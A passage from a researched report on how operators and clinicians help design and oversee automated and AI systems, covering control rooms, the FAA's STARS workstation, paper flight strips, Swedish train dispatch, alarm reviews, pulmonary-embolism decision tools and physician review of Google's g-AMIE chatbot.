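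Delgado and colleagues' figures suggest that participants mostly influence the user interface. They helped shape it in all 80 projects, but they could contribute to technical choices, such as the model's inputs, objective or decision threshold, in only eight. Eight projects let participants shape the system's scope and purpose. Of the 68 projects that collected preferences or values, 57 consulted people only once. The sample comes from research papers, mostly at computing conferences, so hospitals and companies may do better or worse.

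Influence over the screen design of an oversight interface is useful, but a nurse who chooses an alert's colour without any say in its threshold cannot control how often it interrupts her. None of the 80 projects let participants reject AI altogether. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a project whose participants rejected AI would probably not have led to a paper about designing an AI system.

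Lumilo's teachers had unusual influence over the algorithms, but the researchers still decided what to build. In the first interviews, teachers asked to customise and override the tutoring software. Holstein and colleagues limited the prototype to showing teachers what was happening. When teachers used the glasses in class, they became more aware of the tutor's limitations and were frustrated that they could do so little about them. One teacher could not explain to a pupil why the software required twenty problems from one child and two from another. The researchers had good practical reasons to start small, but the teachers' original request was sound.

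Some of the people Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended brief consultation as better than nothing. One said that by "participatory" they often meant two hours. People with jobs and families could not be fully involved in every decision. But Delgado and colleagues reply that participation can be worse than none if it exploits people or replaces something more meaningful. They recommend that a team state at the start why it wants participants, who they will be, what they can change and how. For each of these, the team should say whether participants are consulted, included, treated as collaborators or put in charge. They also want participants to help plan the process and to learn beforehand what the AI can and cannot do.

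Sloane and colleagues propose that consultation should suit its setting, and that partnerships that claim to serve justice should be genuine and long-term. They also suggest a searchable database of failed design projects, including failures of participation, so that later teams can learn from them. Their concern about setting applies to widely sold software. Nurses at one hospital may have chosen a threshold that suits their staffing, but a second hospital with half as many physicians at night will receive the same threshold. To give its own nurses a say, the second hospital would need to repeat at least the replay and the silent run, and have the right to change the threshold.

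## How are operators involved in control rooms and transport?

Nuclear plants, refineries, railways and air traffic control centres have relied on supervised automation for decades. Most of it follows fixed rules and involves no AI, but the operator's job is similar to the ward nurse's, which is to watch a system that is usually right and step in when it goes wrong. Some of these industries have made involving operators a formal step in design, and US auditors have recorded what happened when a large project left much of that involvement too late.

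### Nuclear control rooms

A company that wants to build a nuclear plant in the United States must show the Nuclear Regulatory Commission how it has designed the control room to suit the people who will run it. The Commission's staff review this work using NUREG-0711, a guide by O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, which they also use when a plant applies to amend its licence. The guide divides the work into twelve elements in four phases.

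| Phase | Elements | What operators can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management; review of operating experience; analysis and allocation of functions; task analysis; staffing and qualifications; important human actions | Accounts of past faults and near misses, and of how long tasks take |
| Design | Interface; procedures; training | Trials of prototypes and draft procedures |
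| Verification and validation | Checks of the finished design | Crews who run the simulated plant |
| Implementation and operation | Installation; monitoring of human performance | Reports of problems in daily use |

Function allocation is the decision about what to automate and what to leave to people. An operator who joins the project after this decision can object to a screen's colours, but it is probably too late for her to say she needs to keep control of a particular valve.

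To validate the design, complete crews operate a simulated plant in routine work and emergencies, and the project team compares their performance with limits set beforehand. NUREG-0711 advises against using participants who belong to the design organisation or took part in earlier evaluations, because they may know the design too well to be confused by it.

Problems found only at validation are expensive to fix, so researchers at Idaho National Laboratory involved operators earlier. They worked with a utility that planned to install new digital turbine controls at three plants. The team built prototypes that looked and behaved like the new controls but had only the functions needed for the tests, so they were quick to build. The researchers connected the prototypes to a simulator of the whole plant, and licensed reactor operators tried them in a series of workshops. The laboratory used similar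 methods in modernisation projects at other US plants, including Braidwood, Byron and Palo Verde. In those projects it also used three-dimensional models to show operators how a change would alter the control boards.

A plant simulator responds to what the operator does, unlike the recorded lessons that teachers watched with the Lumilo glasses. If she closes the wrong valve, the simulated pressure changes, so the team can see whether a design leads to mistakes as well as whether operators like it.

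### Late objections to STARS

In 1996, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered new workstations for the controllers who guide aircraft near airports. The Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System, or STARS, was supposed to cost $940 million and reach 172 facilities, starting in 1998. To save time, the FAA chose a commercial system that the contractor, Raytheon, had developed for other countries. It also cut development and testing from an estimated 32 months to 25.

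Controllers did take part at the start. A member of their union led the group that developed the requirements, and controllers helped with the process of choosing a contractor. But for about a year after the FAA signed the contract, it did not ask controllers from a range of facilities to evaluate the system. When they did see it, they had many complaints. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Federal Aviation Administration's Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS)* (1997), a statement to Congress from the Department of Transportation's auditors, lists the main ones:

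- Information appeared in opaque windows that could hide the aircraft behind them.
- Controllers had adjusted the old display's brightness with a knob while they watched the traffic. STARS required four keystrokes and a trackball.
- The old keyboard had its letters in alphabetical order, while the new one was larger and resembled a personal computer's.
- The old display drew a tail behind each aircraft to show where it had been. STARS showed widely spaced dots.
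- Controllers could not adjust the trackball for left- or right-handed use.
- There was no convenient place to write.

The complaint about writing space shows why it was not enough for controllers to help with the requirements. The contract called for a shelf with room for the keyboard set and two pads of paper. The shelf met this requirement, but only if the controller moved the keyboard and trackball to an awkward position. A controller could have discovered this problem by sitting at a prototype and trying to take notes.

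Maintenance technicians also objected that the main system signalled faults with colours and flashing images while its backup used only colours, which could confuse a technician in an emergency. The FAA, Raytheon and the two unions formed a team in 1997 to deal with such problems, according to *Air Traffic Control*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. The team identified 98 improvements to the controllers' interface and 52 to the technicians'.

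Some of the fixes looked cheap, such as making the windows transparent, which was estimated at $1 million and two months of software development. But Raytheon had tightly linked the display software to the software that calculated aircraft positions, so it was difficult to change one without the other. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2002) describes how the FAA had Raytheon separate the two and then develop STARS in successive versions. An early version put new displays on the existing computers so controllers could get used to some changes before others arrived.

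GAO's figures show how the FAA's plans changed:

| Date of estimate | Facilities | First deployment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1996 | 172 | 1998 | $0.94 billion |
| October 1999 | 188 | 2002 | $1.40 billion |
| March 2002 | 73 | 2002 | $1.33 billion |
| April 2004 | 50 | 2003 | $1.46 billion |

The FAA commissioned the system in Philadelphia in June 2003, four and a half years after the date it originally set for the first site. In the meantime, it spent about $90.5 million on interim equipment to keep other facilities running.

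The FAA estimated that its failure to involve controllers and technicians during design had added $500 million and three years to the project. The $500 million is almost the whole budget increase, so the FAA probably attributed too much to one cause. Elsewhere in the same report, GAO says only that the failure contributed to the increase. The new budget also covered functions that the original plan had left out. In 1997, the DOT Office of Inspector General had already found that the software was behind schedule because Raytheon had been slow to hire developers and had more code to write than expected. Late involvement was clearly expensive, but nobody has isolated how much of the extra cost it caused.

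GAO contrasts STARS with ASDE-X, a system that helps controllers track aircraft and vehicles on the ground at airports. Controllers and technicians were involved from the first discussions of what ASDE-X should do through design and testing. It entered service five months late, and its cost rose by about 20%, from $424 million to $510 million. GAO also credits the programme managers' technical expertise, and the two systems are different, so the comparison cannot show how much early involvement saved.

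The FAA had received good advice before it bought STARS. In 1994, after an earlier modernisation programme failed, the research organisation Mitre advised it to use more prototypes and to involve controller teams at better times. Mitre also recommended collecting objective data to check those teams' opinions, much as a hospital might test nurses' requests against past cases.

Requirements caused problems again when STARS reached 11 of the largest facilities. *Management Advisory on Weaknesses With Site-Specific Deployment Requirements and Specialist Training* reports that in 2013 auditors saw a significant risk of further delays and overruns, largely because the software requirements were unstable. The auditors investigated further after a complaint about Dallas/Fort Worth, the first of these sites.

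### Paper flight strips in Paris

French controllers were better able to stop a system they disliked. Mackay explains in *Is Paper Safer?* that they have the final say because they, unlike the computers, can go to jail after an accident. They had resisted most attempts to replace the paper flight strip, a printed slip that shows an aircraft's identity, route and altitude, and on which controllers write the instructions they give. Many engineers attributed this resistance to a dislike of computers or of change in general.

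To find out what the strips were for, researchers spent four months with one team at the Athis-Mons centre near Paris, which handles high-altitude traffic between airports. They took notes on more than 100 hours of work and filmed about half of it. Much of the strips' value came from handling them. A controller holds a strip as a reminder to deal with that aircraft next, and puts two strips side by side if their aircraft might come too close to each other. A colleague can demand a controller's attention without interrupting a radio call by standing up and sliding a new strip into the middle of the board. Writing also helps controllers remember. One said she did not always reread her notes, but it mattered that she could write them.

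Controllers also check each aircraft in turn, first on the radar and then on its strip, whether they have one aircraft or two dozen. Several distrusted software that would take over this routine in busy periods. They feared the work would become so dull in quiet periods that they would stop paying attention. Their objection applies to any automation that leaves a person with little to do but watch.

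*Reinventing the Familiar* (Mackay, Fayard and colleagues, 1998) describes a nine-month design project with controllers from the same team. The researchers proposed keeping the paper strips and connecting them to a computer. The controllers acted out ideas with cardboard mock-ups while a researcher faked the computer's responses. Later, they tried working prototypes with simulated air traffic.

In one prototype, a controller could tap a strip to highlight the aircraft on the radar. A controller suggested highlighting its route as well, but others argued that students would then avoid memorising the routes. They settled on one tap for the aircraft and two for the route. Visitors and managers liked the idea of letting controllers correct the computer's flight plan by writing on a strip. The controllers generally rejected it as too complex, since a colleague could already make the correction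 on a touch screen at a convenient moment. They also refused to write anything that only the computer would use.

They were more positive about functions that reduced telephone calls. Before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the two controllers must agree on its altitude, and the one who calls cannot tell whether the other is handling an emergency. In the prototype, the altitude that one controller wrote appeared on the other's strip, and an underline marked their agreement. This also simplified the software, which only had to send an image of the handwriting because a person would read the number.

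Mackay and colleagues report which ideas the controllers liked, but not whether the controllers worked faster or made fewer mistakes with them. The researchers acknowledge that they began with a bias towards physical objects. Controllers in Maastricht already worked without strips, so paper was not essential, although they still wrote notes to themselves. The study is probably most useful for its account of what the strips do, which a designer could use to judge an electronic replacement.

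### Train dispatch in Sweden

In Sweden, researchers and train dispatchers collaborated in a similar way, and the result went into daily use. Dispatchers decide which train goes first and where trains pass each other on single track. *A human-computer interaction approach to train traffic control*, a thesis from the project, dates the project's start to 1996 and describes how researchers worked closely with traffic professionals to learn how dispatchers worked and what made the job difficult.

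The research led to a different division of labour between dispatcher and automation, which *Future Train Traffic Control*, another thesis, calls a change from "control by exception" to "control by replanning". Suppose a freight train is running ten minutes late and will hold up an express on a single-track line. Under control by exception, the dispatcher steps in when the conflict is close, perhaps by overriding the automatic route setting. Under control by replanning, she moves the meeting point to another station as soon as she sees the delay. *Development And Implementation Of New Principles And Systems For Train Traffic Control*, by Sandblad, Andersson and colleagues, explains that automated systems then normally carry out the updated plan. The dispatcher knows what the automation will do next because she can see the plan and has approved it.

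After tests in a simulated environment, the Swedish Rail Administration decided to build a working system called STEG. According to Uppsala University's *STEG*, the system began operating at the Norrköping control centre in April 2008, on part of the main line from Stockholm to southern Sweden. The researchers evaluated it in May, made changes, and started a new test period in September. They evaluated it again in November and December, and the centre kept using it afterwards.

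*Future Train Traffic Control* reports that dispatchers were satisfied with STEG. They had used it to run real trains, so their satisfaction is better evidence than approval of a mock-up. But the research also aimed to improve punctuality, and their satisfaction does not show that fewer trains ran late.

*The GMOC Model*, a thesis that draws on the same work, concludes that operators find automation transparent and helpful when they can clearly observe it and have enough control over it. It also argues that displays should show the full complexity of a process. Many of the nurses in earlier studies instead wanted a short display with only the essentials. This may be because a dispatcher watches the traffic plan for a whole shift, while a nurse looks at a risk score between other tasks.

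A well-designed system can still have problems when it is introduced in a new workplace. In *All or nothing*, Isaksson-Lutteman, Sandblad and colleagues (2012) studied two control centres that received STEG under different circumstances. They argue that users need to be central to deployment as well as design.

### Alarm reviews in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants often need operators' help after a control system is running. Adding an alarm to a digital system costs almost nothing, so alarms accumulate until nobody can respond to them all. Two widely used guides, the standard ISA-18.2 and the British publication EEMUA 191, address this problem. One remedy is alarm rationalisation, in which operators and engineers review each alarm, asking what could cause it, what would happen if nobody responded, what the operator should do and how much time she has. If an alarm requires no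 action, they remove it or turn it into a log entry.

Suppose a tank fills by 1% of its capacity each minute and has a high-level alarm at 95%. When the alarm sounds, the operator has five minutes to prevent an overflow. An engineer may think this is enough, because the operator can close the inlet valve from her screen in seconds. The operator may know that the valve sticks, and that a colleague then needs twelve minutes to walk to the tank and close it by hand. The team could lower the alarm to 85%, which would allow fifteen minutes, or have someone repair the valve.

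*Make some alarming moves*, an article from the control-system maker Emerson, gives the benchmarks in ISA-18.2. An average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and two in ten minutes is the most an operator can manage. In the article's 20-minute sample from a control room, operators received eight new alarms, acted on two of them and ignored twelve older alarms that were still active. ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status* describes a site where old alarms often filled three or four pages and the alarm horn had been off since the system was commissioned. The article argues that if a plant makes sure each alarm is justified, it won't need to control the number of alarms separately.

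Some plants start much further from the benchmark. Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues, engineers at a Kuwaiti oil company, report that before the review, one part of a new refinery produced more than 450 alarms an hour for each operator, or about one every eight seconds.

Published results come largely from the companies that sell the software. At the Irving Oil refinery in Saint John, Canada, a team reviewed all the alarms for two units with input from operations staff. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* (2012) reports the 35 percent figure from the supplier, Honeywell. At Shell's Sierras Blancas site in Argentina, each operator had been receiving 60 to 80 alarms an hour. Honeywell's *Shell achieves 90% reduction in operator alarm loading* implies that six to eight an hour remained, which is close to the ISA-18.2 benchmark but at least twice Shell's own target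 of three. Emerson reports that a Rompetrol refinery cut its alarms from more than two million a month to fewer than 50,000.

Even if these figures are accurate, they do not show that the plants became safer, because a team can reduce the count by deleting alarms that operators need. How well operators deal with faults would be a more informative measure. A study of process-plant displays, summarised in the trade magazine PTQ (2025), found that operators successfully handled 96% of abnormal situations with redesigned displays, compared with 70% on traditional ones, and took 10.6 minutes instead of 18.1. They noticed trouble before any alarm sounded 48% of the time, compared with 10% on traditional displays. These gains are large, but the summary does not report whether operators helped design the new displays.

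### AI assistants and remote driving

Researchers now want to put AI into some of the same control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. AI4REALNET, a European research project, is working on assistants for operators in all three. The framework is a design proposal, so its claims about how people and AI should share the work still need testing with operators.

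It reviews several ideas, including an AI agent for power grids that alerts the operator in advance when it has little confidence in its next action. Another system would combine AI, human operators and a digital twin, which is a simulated copy of the grid. The people and the software would learn from each other, and the system would reassign tasks between them as conditions changed. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) proposes an assistant that exchanges information with the operator, but leaves the first complete versions and their evaluation to later work.

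Experience with older automation suggests that an operator who has left routine decisions to an assistant may need several minutes to understand the state of the grid before making a difficult one, so "in advance" in these plans has to mean early enough for that. Grid operators could help set this time in a simulator, where the team can also measure whether operators catch the assistant's mistakes. If the system reassigns tasks, everyone must always know who is responsible for each one. In Paris, controllers knew that whoever picked up an aircraft's strip during a handover was responsible for that aircraft. An AI assistant would need an equally obvious signal when it reassigns a task.

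STEG suggests another arrangement, in which the assistant proposes changes to a shared plan, the operator edits the plan, and the automation carries it out. This would keep the operator involved before the automation acts, but it would take time. On a power grid, some faults spread too quickly for a person to approve each response, so operators and engineers would need to agree beforehand on what the software may do alone.

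Remote operators of automated vehicles have even less time to work out what is happening. Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a human technical supervisor, who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the vehicle. A supervisor with several vehicles may not be watching the one that stops and signals for help. She must find out where it is, what it has detected and why it stopped, while other drivers wait behind it. A design team could replay recorded stops and measure how long supervisors take to make a sound decision with different displays. The team could also ask supervisors which situations the vehicle should hand over to them, which teams in other industries have sometimes decided before involving operators.

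## Do gains in simulation survive in live clinical use?

A tool that improves decisions in a simulation may change little in a hospital. Reactor operators in a plant simulator use whichever controls the researchers give them, but clinicians at work can leave a new screen closed, use a website they already know or decide from experience.

Clinicians helped shape three tools that have since gone into use. PE Dx and another tool for hospital inpatients help physicians diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. AWARE rearranges the records of intensive care patients. All three support clinicians' own decisions and are not used to oversee an AI system. They are still relevant because designers of oversight interfaces also have to get busy people to look at a screen when it could help them. The cases are less informative about catching an AI's errors, which was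 not these clinicians' job.

Three kinds of measure matter here, and one can improve without the others. Usability measures cover speed, effort and satisfaction. Process measures cover how clinicians did the work, such as whether they ordered the right test. Outcome measures cover what happened to patients, such as how many died. For example, a physician may like a tool and finish sooner with it, yet order the same tests as before.

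### The design of PE Dx

A CT scan of the lung arteries can show a clot, but it exposes the patient to radiation, so physicians following guidelines estimate the risk first. They start with the Wells' score, which gives points for seven criteria, including a fast heart rate. If the score is above 6, they order a CT scan straight away. If it is from 2 to 6, they order a D-dimer, a blood test. A normal result effectively rules out a clot at that level of risk, while a raised one leads to a scan. If the score is below 2, they go through a second checklist, called PERC. They order a D-dimer if any item applies and can stop if none does.

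In *Health IT-Supported Process for Preventing and Managing Venous Thromboembolism*, Carayon, Brown and colleagues (2019) describe how they designed software to guide physicians through these steps. They interviewed 23 clinicians from three US emergency departments and held two small focus groups. The information physicians needed was in nine places in the record system, and there were up to 26 sequences of steps for reaching it. Six specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with tools and systems, then met two clinicians for nine design sessions lasting 13.5 hours in total.

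The team built PE Dx into the hospital's record system. It fills in some criteria from the patient's data, adds up the score and recommends the next step. Answers carry over from the Wells' score to PERC, which appears only when the physician needs it. She can see how many points each criterion adds and change the heart rate if the recorded one is misleading.

Clinicians supplied much of the information behind PE Dx, but the specialists outnumbered them three to one in the design sessions, so the project was closer to user-centred design than to full co-design.

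### Thirty-two physicians in a simulation

*Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support* (Carayon, Hoonakker and colleagues, 2020) tested PE Dx with 24 emergency physicians in training and eight senior ones. Each physician worked through five invented patient cases with MDCalc, a website that many physicians use to calculate risk scores. About a week later, they worked through five similar cases with PE Dx.

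| Average result | MDCalc | PE Dx |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate decisions | 84% | 94% |
| Time per patient | 117 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Clicks per patient | 16.5 | 17.9 |
| Windows and other screen elements used per patient | 15.5 | 10.2 |
| Perceived workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 3.6 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The physicians made 160 decisions with each tool, so these percentages correspond to 26 inappropriate decisions with MDCalc and nine with PE Dx, a large improvement in a process measure. Twenty-eight of the 32 physicians preferred PE Dx, the tool with which the group also made fewer inappropriate decisions.

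Some of the improvement may have come from practice. All the physicians used MDCalc first, and the second set of patients differed from the first only in minor details. Carayon and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, but they could have tested it by having half the physicians start with PE Dx.

The definition of an appropriate decision also favoured PE Dx, because a decision had to match the guideline and PE Dx displayed the guideline's recommendation. In eight of the nine inappropriate decisions, the physician departed from that recommendation, usually by ordering nothing when PE Dx recommended a D-dimer. In the ninth, the physician entered a wrong value and apparently followed the wrong advice that resulted. Only this one of the 160 decisions resembles an overseer's task of catching a faulty output. The simulation therefore shows that PE Dx helped physicians to follow the guideline,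 but not that they could tell when its advice was wrong.

The researchers also told the physicians to use the tool for every patient. This was reasonable in a comparison of two tools, but it meant nobody had to notice a possible embolism, remember PE Dx and decide to open it.

### Well liked but little used

The University of Wisconsin's hospital introduced PE Dx in its emergency department in December 2018. Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues (2022) surveyed the department's physicians for *Usability of a Human Factors-based Clinical Decision Support in the Emergency Department*, and 47 (56%) replied. The respondents rated the usability of PE Dx highly, as the physicians in the simulation had. They also agreed that diagnosing pulmonary embolism is a major problem and that risk scores can help. But use of PE Dx was low, mainly because it did not fit their workflow.

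PE Dx therefore kept its high usability rating in live use, but it could have improved decisions only for the few patients for whom physicians opened it. A team that had surveyed only satisfaction would probably have called the tool a success.

For *Post-implementation usability evaluation of a human factors-based clinical decision support* (2023), Salwei, Hoonakker and colleagues interviewed 12 of the department's physicians and identified 294 remarks about what helped or hindered them. Of these, 68% concerned the principles that the designers had applied, such as reducing data entry. The rest fell into 18 new categories, which the researchers interpret as gaps in the design process. Several barriers involved the physical environment, the organisation of the department or teamwork, which a physician working alone at a computer on invented patients would hardly have encountered.

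The researchers had also looked for obstacles before the release. In *Usability Barriers and Facilitators of a Human Factors Engineering-based Clinical Decision Support*, Salwei, Carayon and colleagues (2021) analysed interviews with the physicians from the simulation. These physicians had used PE Dx for about half an hour, so they had to guess how it would fit into a shift.

A tool can fit one aspect of clinical workflow well and another badly. HIP's *Workflow integration analysis of a human factors-based clinical decision support*, a summary from a University of Wisconsin research programme, reports that researchers identified 25 components of workflow integration from the interviews. They grouped these under time, flow, level and the part of the patient's journey that the tool covers. Suppose a nurse takes blood for a D-dimer when the patient arrives, before any physician has seen him.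 A physician could then complete PE Dx in a minute, but the result would still come too late to decide whether the patient needed the blood test. The early interviews for PE Dx included four nurses, but only physicians took part in the simulation.

### AWARE in intensive care

AWARE, which Mayo Clinic developed around the information intensive care clinicians said they needed, did better in live use. It runs on top of the ordinary record system and arranges data by body system, so everything about the lungs is in one place. Most record systems arrange data by type, with laboratory results on one screen and medicines on another. AWARE's main screen for a patient has a box for each of seven body systems. A box turns yellow if a value is out of range and red if it is far out of range.

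*The Impact of Visualization Dashboards on Quality of Care and Clinician Satisfaction*, a review, reports that in a 2015 stepped-wedge trial, clinicians spent less time gathering data before ward rounds when they had AWARE. In a stepped-wedge trial, groups switch to the new tool one after another, in random order, until all have it. Researchers can compare the groups that have switched with those still waiting, so they are less likely to mistake the effect of a hospital-wide change, such as a bad flu season, for an effect of the tool.

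This gain may have appeared in live use because clinicians already gather data before rounds, which gives them a routine reason to open AWARE. PE Dx, by contrast, is useful only once a physician suspects a pulmonary embolism. The time saved with AWARE is a gain in usability, but it does not show that clinicians noticed more problems or treated patients better.

Mayo Clinic researchers also compared the outcomes of 983 patients treated before AWARE with those of 856 treated after it. Because the comparison group is historical, any difference in outcomes could be partly or wholly due to other changes between the two periods. If intensive care staff had learned a better way to take patients off ventilators, for example, later patients would have gone home sooner even with the old screens. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences, such as age and severity of illness, but not for an unrecorded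 change in practice. A randomised trial of patient outcomes would largely avoid this problem.

A newer randomised trial uses simulation again. According to its 2025 protocol, *Investigating Information Visualization to Combat Information Overload in Electronic Health Records*, participants will review four patient cases. The researchers have built these cases with the same data in AWARE and in the hospitals' own record systems, so any difference will be easier to attribute to the display. But participants will learn AWARE from a demonstration, while they may have used their own system for years, so the trial could underestimate how much AWARE would help someone who used it every day. As with PE Dx, the trial also cannot show whether clinicians would choose to use the tool.

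### Fewer tests for inpatients

The third tool, also developed through a human-centred process, supports the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism. *Deployment of a human centred clinical decision support system for pulmonary embolism* (2024) compared diagnosis on inpatient units at two hospitals before and after the tool was introduced. CT scans of the lung arteries fell from 75.4% of cases to 61.9%, and D-dimer tests from 55.7% to 42.9%, and both falls are unlikely to be due to chance.

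These are changes in the care of real patients, which PE Dx has not shown. But they are process measures, and fewer tests are not always better. Physicians should skip the D-dimer and go straight to a scan when a patient is at high risk, but not when the risk is moderate. Fewer scans benefit patients only if physicians miss no more clots than before.

The researchers also scored how closely physicians followed the recommended steps. After the tool's introduction, the median adherence score was 0.80 when physicians used the Wells' score and 0.60 when they did not. This difference does not measure the tool's effect, because physicians who calculate a risk score are probably more inclined to follow guidelines anyway. A smaller difference also appeared when the researchers analysed the periods before and after the tool's introduction together. Some physicians still did not use the Wells' score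 when they had a tool to calculate it.

Like the outcome comparison for AWARE, this study has a historical control, which is common in this field. Carayon, Brown and colleagues reviewed 42 studies of decision support in emergency departments and found that 76% used a before-and-after design, while only three were randomised trials. Most (83%) reported positive effects, but other changes in the hospitals may have produced some of them.

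### When the tool appears

One physician in the simulation praised PE Dx because it took a single click to reach. But if nothing on the screen prompts physicians to use the tool, they have to remember it while thinking about the patient's symptoms, possibly while someone else is asking for their attention.

Clinicians often forget about a tool or don't know it exists. *Survey of PE risk stratification methods in the ED* asked clinicians in three emergency departments why they did not use the risk calculators built into their record systems. Of 82 answers, 16 were that the tool was hard to find and 14 that the clinician did not know about it or was unfamiliar with it. Only 11 mentioned extra time or clicks. A better layout would not solve the first two problems, which account for 30 of the answers.

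A hospital can tie a decision support tool to an action that physicians already take. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, did this in June 2022, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism*. A panel designed the tool in two weeks. It ran whenever a physician at any of the group's nine hospitals ordered a CT scan for pulmonary embolism, and it let the order go ahead if the patient had a positive D-dimer from the previous two days. The number of scans fell after the tool was introduced.

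The two projects are not comparable, so they don't show that a well-placed prompt matters more than years of careful design. Mass General Brigham introduced its tool because of a global shortage of the contrast dye used in these scans, so its physicians already had a strong reason to order fewer. If the tool had mainly prevented scans of patients without clots, the share of scans that found a clot should have risen, but it hardly changed, from 15.2% to 16.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

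Another drawback of a prompt at the CT order is that the physician has already made up her mind. Earlier prompts reach her while she is still deciding, but they interrupt her about many patients who turn out not to need the tool. *Usability Testing of a Complex Clinical Decision Support Tool* (Press, 2015) reported near-live simulations of PE Calc, an earlier tool for the same diagnosis. Even after the tests, there was no agreement on where in the workflow it should appear.

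### What the tool competes with

PE Calc later had the same problem as PE Dx. Only 15% of clinicians adopted it, though those who did ordered 37% fewer CT scans. If adopters and non-adopters would otherwise each have ordered the same number of scans on average, the tool reduced the total by only about 5.6% (0.15 × 37%). Doubling adoption would have reduced scans as much as doubling the tool's effect on each adopter, and would probably have been easier.

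Richardson, Dauber-Decker and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Use of Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 12 emergency clinicians about why they did not use such a tool. According to a later protocol from the same project, *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support*, many thought their own judgement already took account of everything in the Wells' score. They also feared missing an embolism, which could lead to a departmental review or a lawsuit. Advice not to scan does little to ease that fear, however pleasant the tool is to use.

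These answers are evidence of a weakness in the PE Dx simulation, which compared PE Dx with a website. PE Dx was faster, partly because physicians did not have to switch between the website and the patient's record. It took slightly more clicks because the designers required an answer to every Wells' criterion to prevent wrong scores. On a shift, however, a physician who relies on her own judgement uses no calculator, so using PE Dx would add about 18 clicks to her work.

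The MDCalc website is also a strong competitor to PE Dx among physicians who do use a calculator. Before the simulation, 81% of the physicians already used MDCalc for the Wells' score and 91% for PERC. A quarter of them mainly used it on their phones, which they can take to the bedside. PE Dx lists the criteria the same way as MDCalc so that physicians would find it familiar, but this also meant that they lost little by staying with MDCalc.

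Practitioners can have similar alternatives to an oversight interface. The ward nurse's new screen shows the risk trend beside the vital signs, but she can also look at the bedside monitor, ask the nurse from the previous shift or go and see the patient. Nobody should force her to open the screen if she uses these sources because they are better, but the team should move it if she uses them because the screen is two menus away.

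### Who is still there to use it

Staff turnover can also weaken a tool's effect, because the people who learned to use it leave. Of the 32 physicians who took part in the PE Dx simulation between April and June 2018, 24 were in a three-year training programme, eight from each year. US training years normally end in June, so most of the eight final-year trainees had probably finished before PE Dx went live in December. The other 16 would normally have finished by the summer of 2020. Their replacements had not taken part in the design or the simulation, and may have arrived with MDCalc already on their phones.

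Some hospitals assign people to keep a tool in use. *Sustainability of a Clinical Decision Support Intervention for Outpatient Care* describes an earlier trial of software that helped emergency physicians decide which patients with pulmonary embolism could safely go home. Each department with the software had a "champion" who taught colleagues, promoted the software and gave them feedback on their decisions. Over eight months, these departments safely sent more patients home, while the comparison departments did not change. The trial tested the software and the champions together, so a hospital that buys only the software should not expect the same result.

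A design team can look for some of these problems before release by running a simulation in which the new tool is available but nobody tells participants to use it. Participants would have several patients, interruptions, and their usual phones and websites, and some would be new staff who had not seen the tool before. The team would count how often participants opened the tool when it could have helped. After release, the team should keep measuring use as a share of all patients for whom the tool was relevant. For PE Dx, this would include every patient who had a CT scan for suspected embolism without anyone opening the tool.

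## What changes when the AI writes text or acts in many steps?

A nurse who doubts a risk score can count the patient's breaths and know within a minute or so whether to believe it. The ward software might also draft the handover note for the morning shift, with about 25 separate statements about the patient's oxygen, medicines, allergies and plan for the day. If one statement says the patient took her evening blood thinner when she refused it, it will read as smoothly as the other 24, so the nurse will have no reason to double-check it.

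To find the error, she would have to compare every statement with the charts, the medication record and her own memory. If writing the note herself would take ten minutes and checking the AI's version properly takes eight, the AI saves her two minutes. She can save more by skimming, but she will miss errors. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no sentence to check.

### A cockpit designed with ten physicians

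AMIE, a research chatbot from Google, interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. In many countries, a licensed professional must take responsibility for a diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests a version called g-AMIE ("guardrailed" AMIE), which takes a patient's history but is not supposed to give individual advice. A second program checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain a diagnosis or recommendation. After the conversation, the software writes a medical note with proposed diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reviews all this later on a screen called the clinician cockpit, and the patient receives no advice until the physician approves it.

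To design the cockpit, the researchers held one-hour video calls with ten outpatient physicians with six to more than 30 years of experience. In the first half, they asked how the physicians take over a patient from a colleague and use charts to make decisions. They then asked each physician to imagine the AI as a junior doctor texting for approval. Each physician spent 20 minutes sketching a screen for working with it, then explained the sketch.

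All ten wanted a SOAP note, a standard format they knew from training. It separates what the patient reports (subjective), what staff measured (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). They also wanted to see the full transcript, so they could check what the AI based its conclusions on, and to edit every section of the note. A designer then drafted the interface from these findings (Stutz and Harris, 2025, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*).

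The finished cockpit shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Below the message, the physician chooses whether to send it or ask the patient to come back for a follow-up consultation.

The physicians influenced what the screen contained, but the researchers had already decided its purpose. The researchers' instructions said that the AI would ask the physician for final approval of each diagnosis and plan, so the sessions were unlikely to reveal whether physicians would rather review only the risky cases or join a conversation in progress.

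### Sixty simulated patients

Actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. They went through each case three times by text chat: with g-AMIE, with one of 20 physicians early in their careers, and with one of 20 nurse practitioners or physician assistants, who often work under a physician's supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as g-AMIE, and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing whether a person or the AI had done the interview. Another 19 physicians rated the results.

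| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First diagnosis correct (graded by an AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
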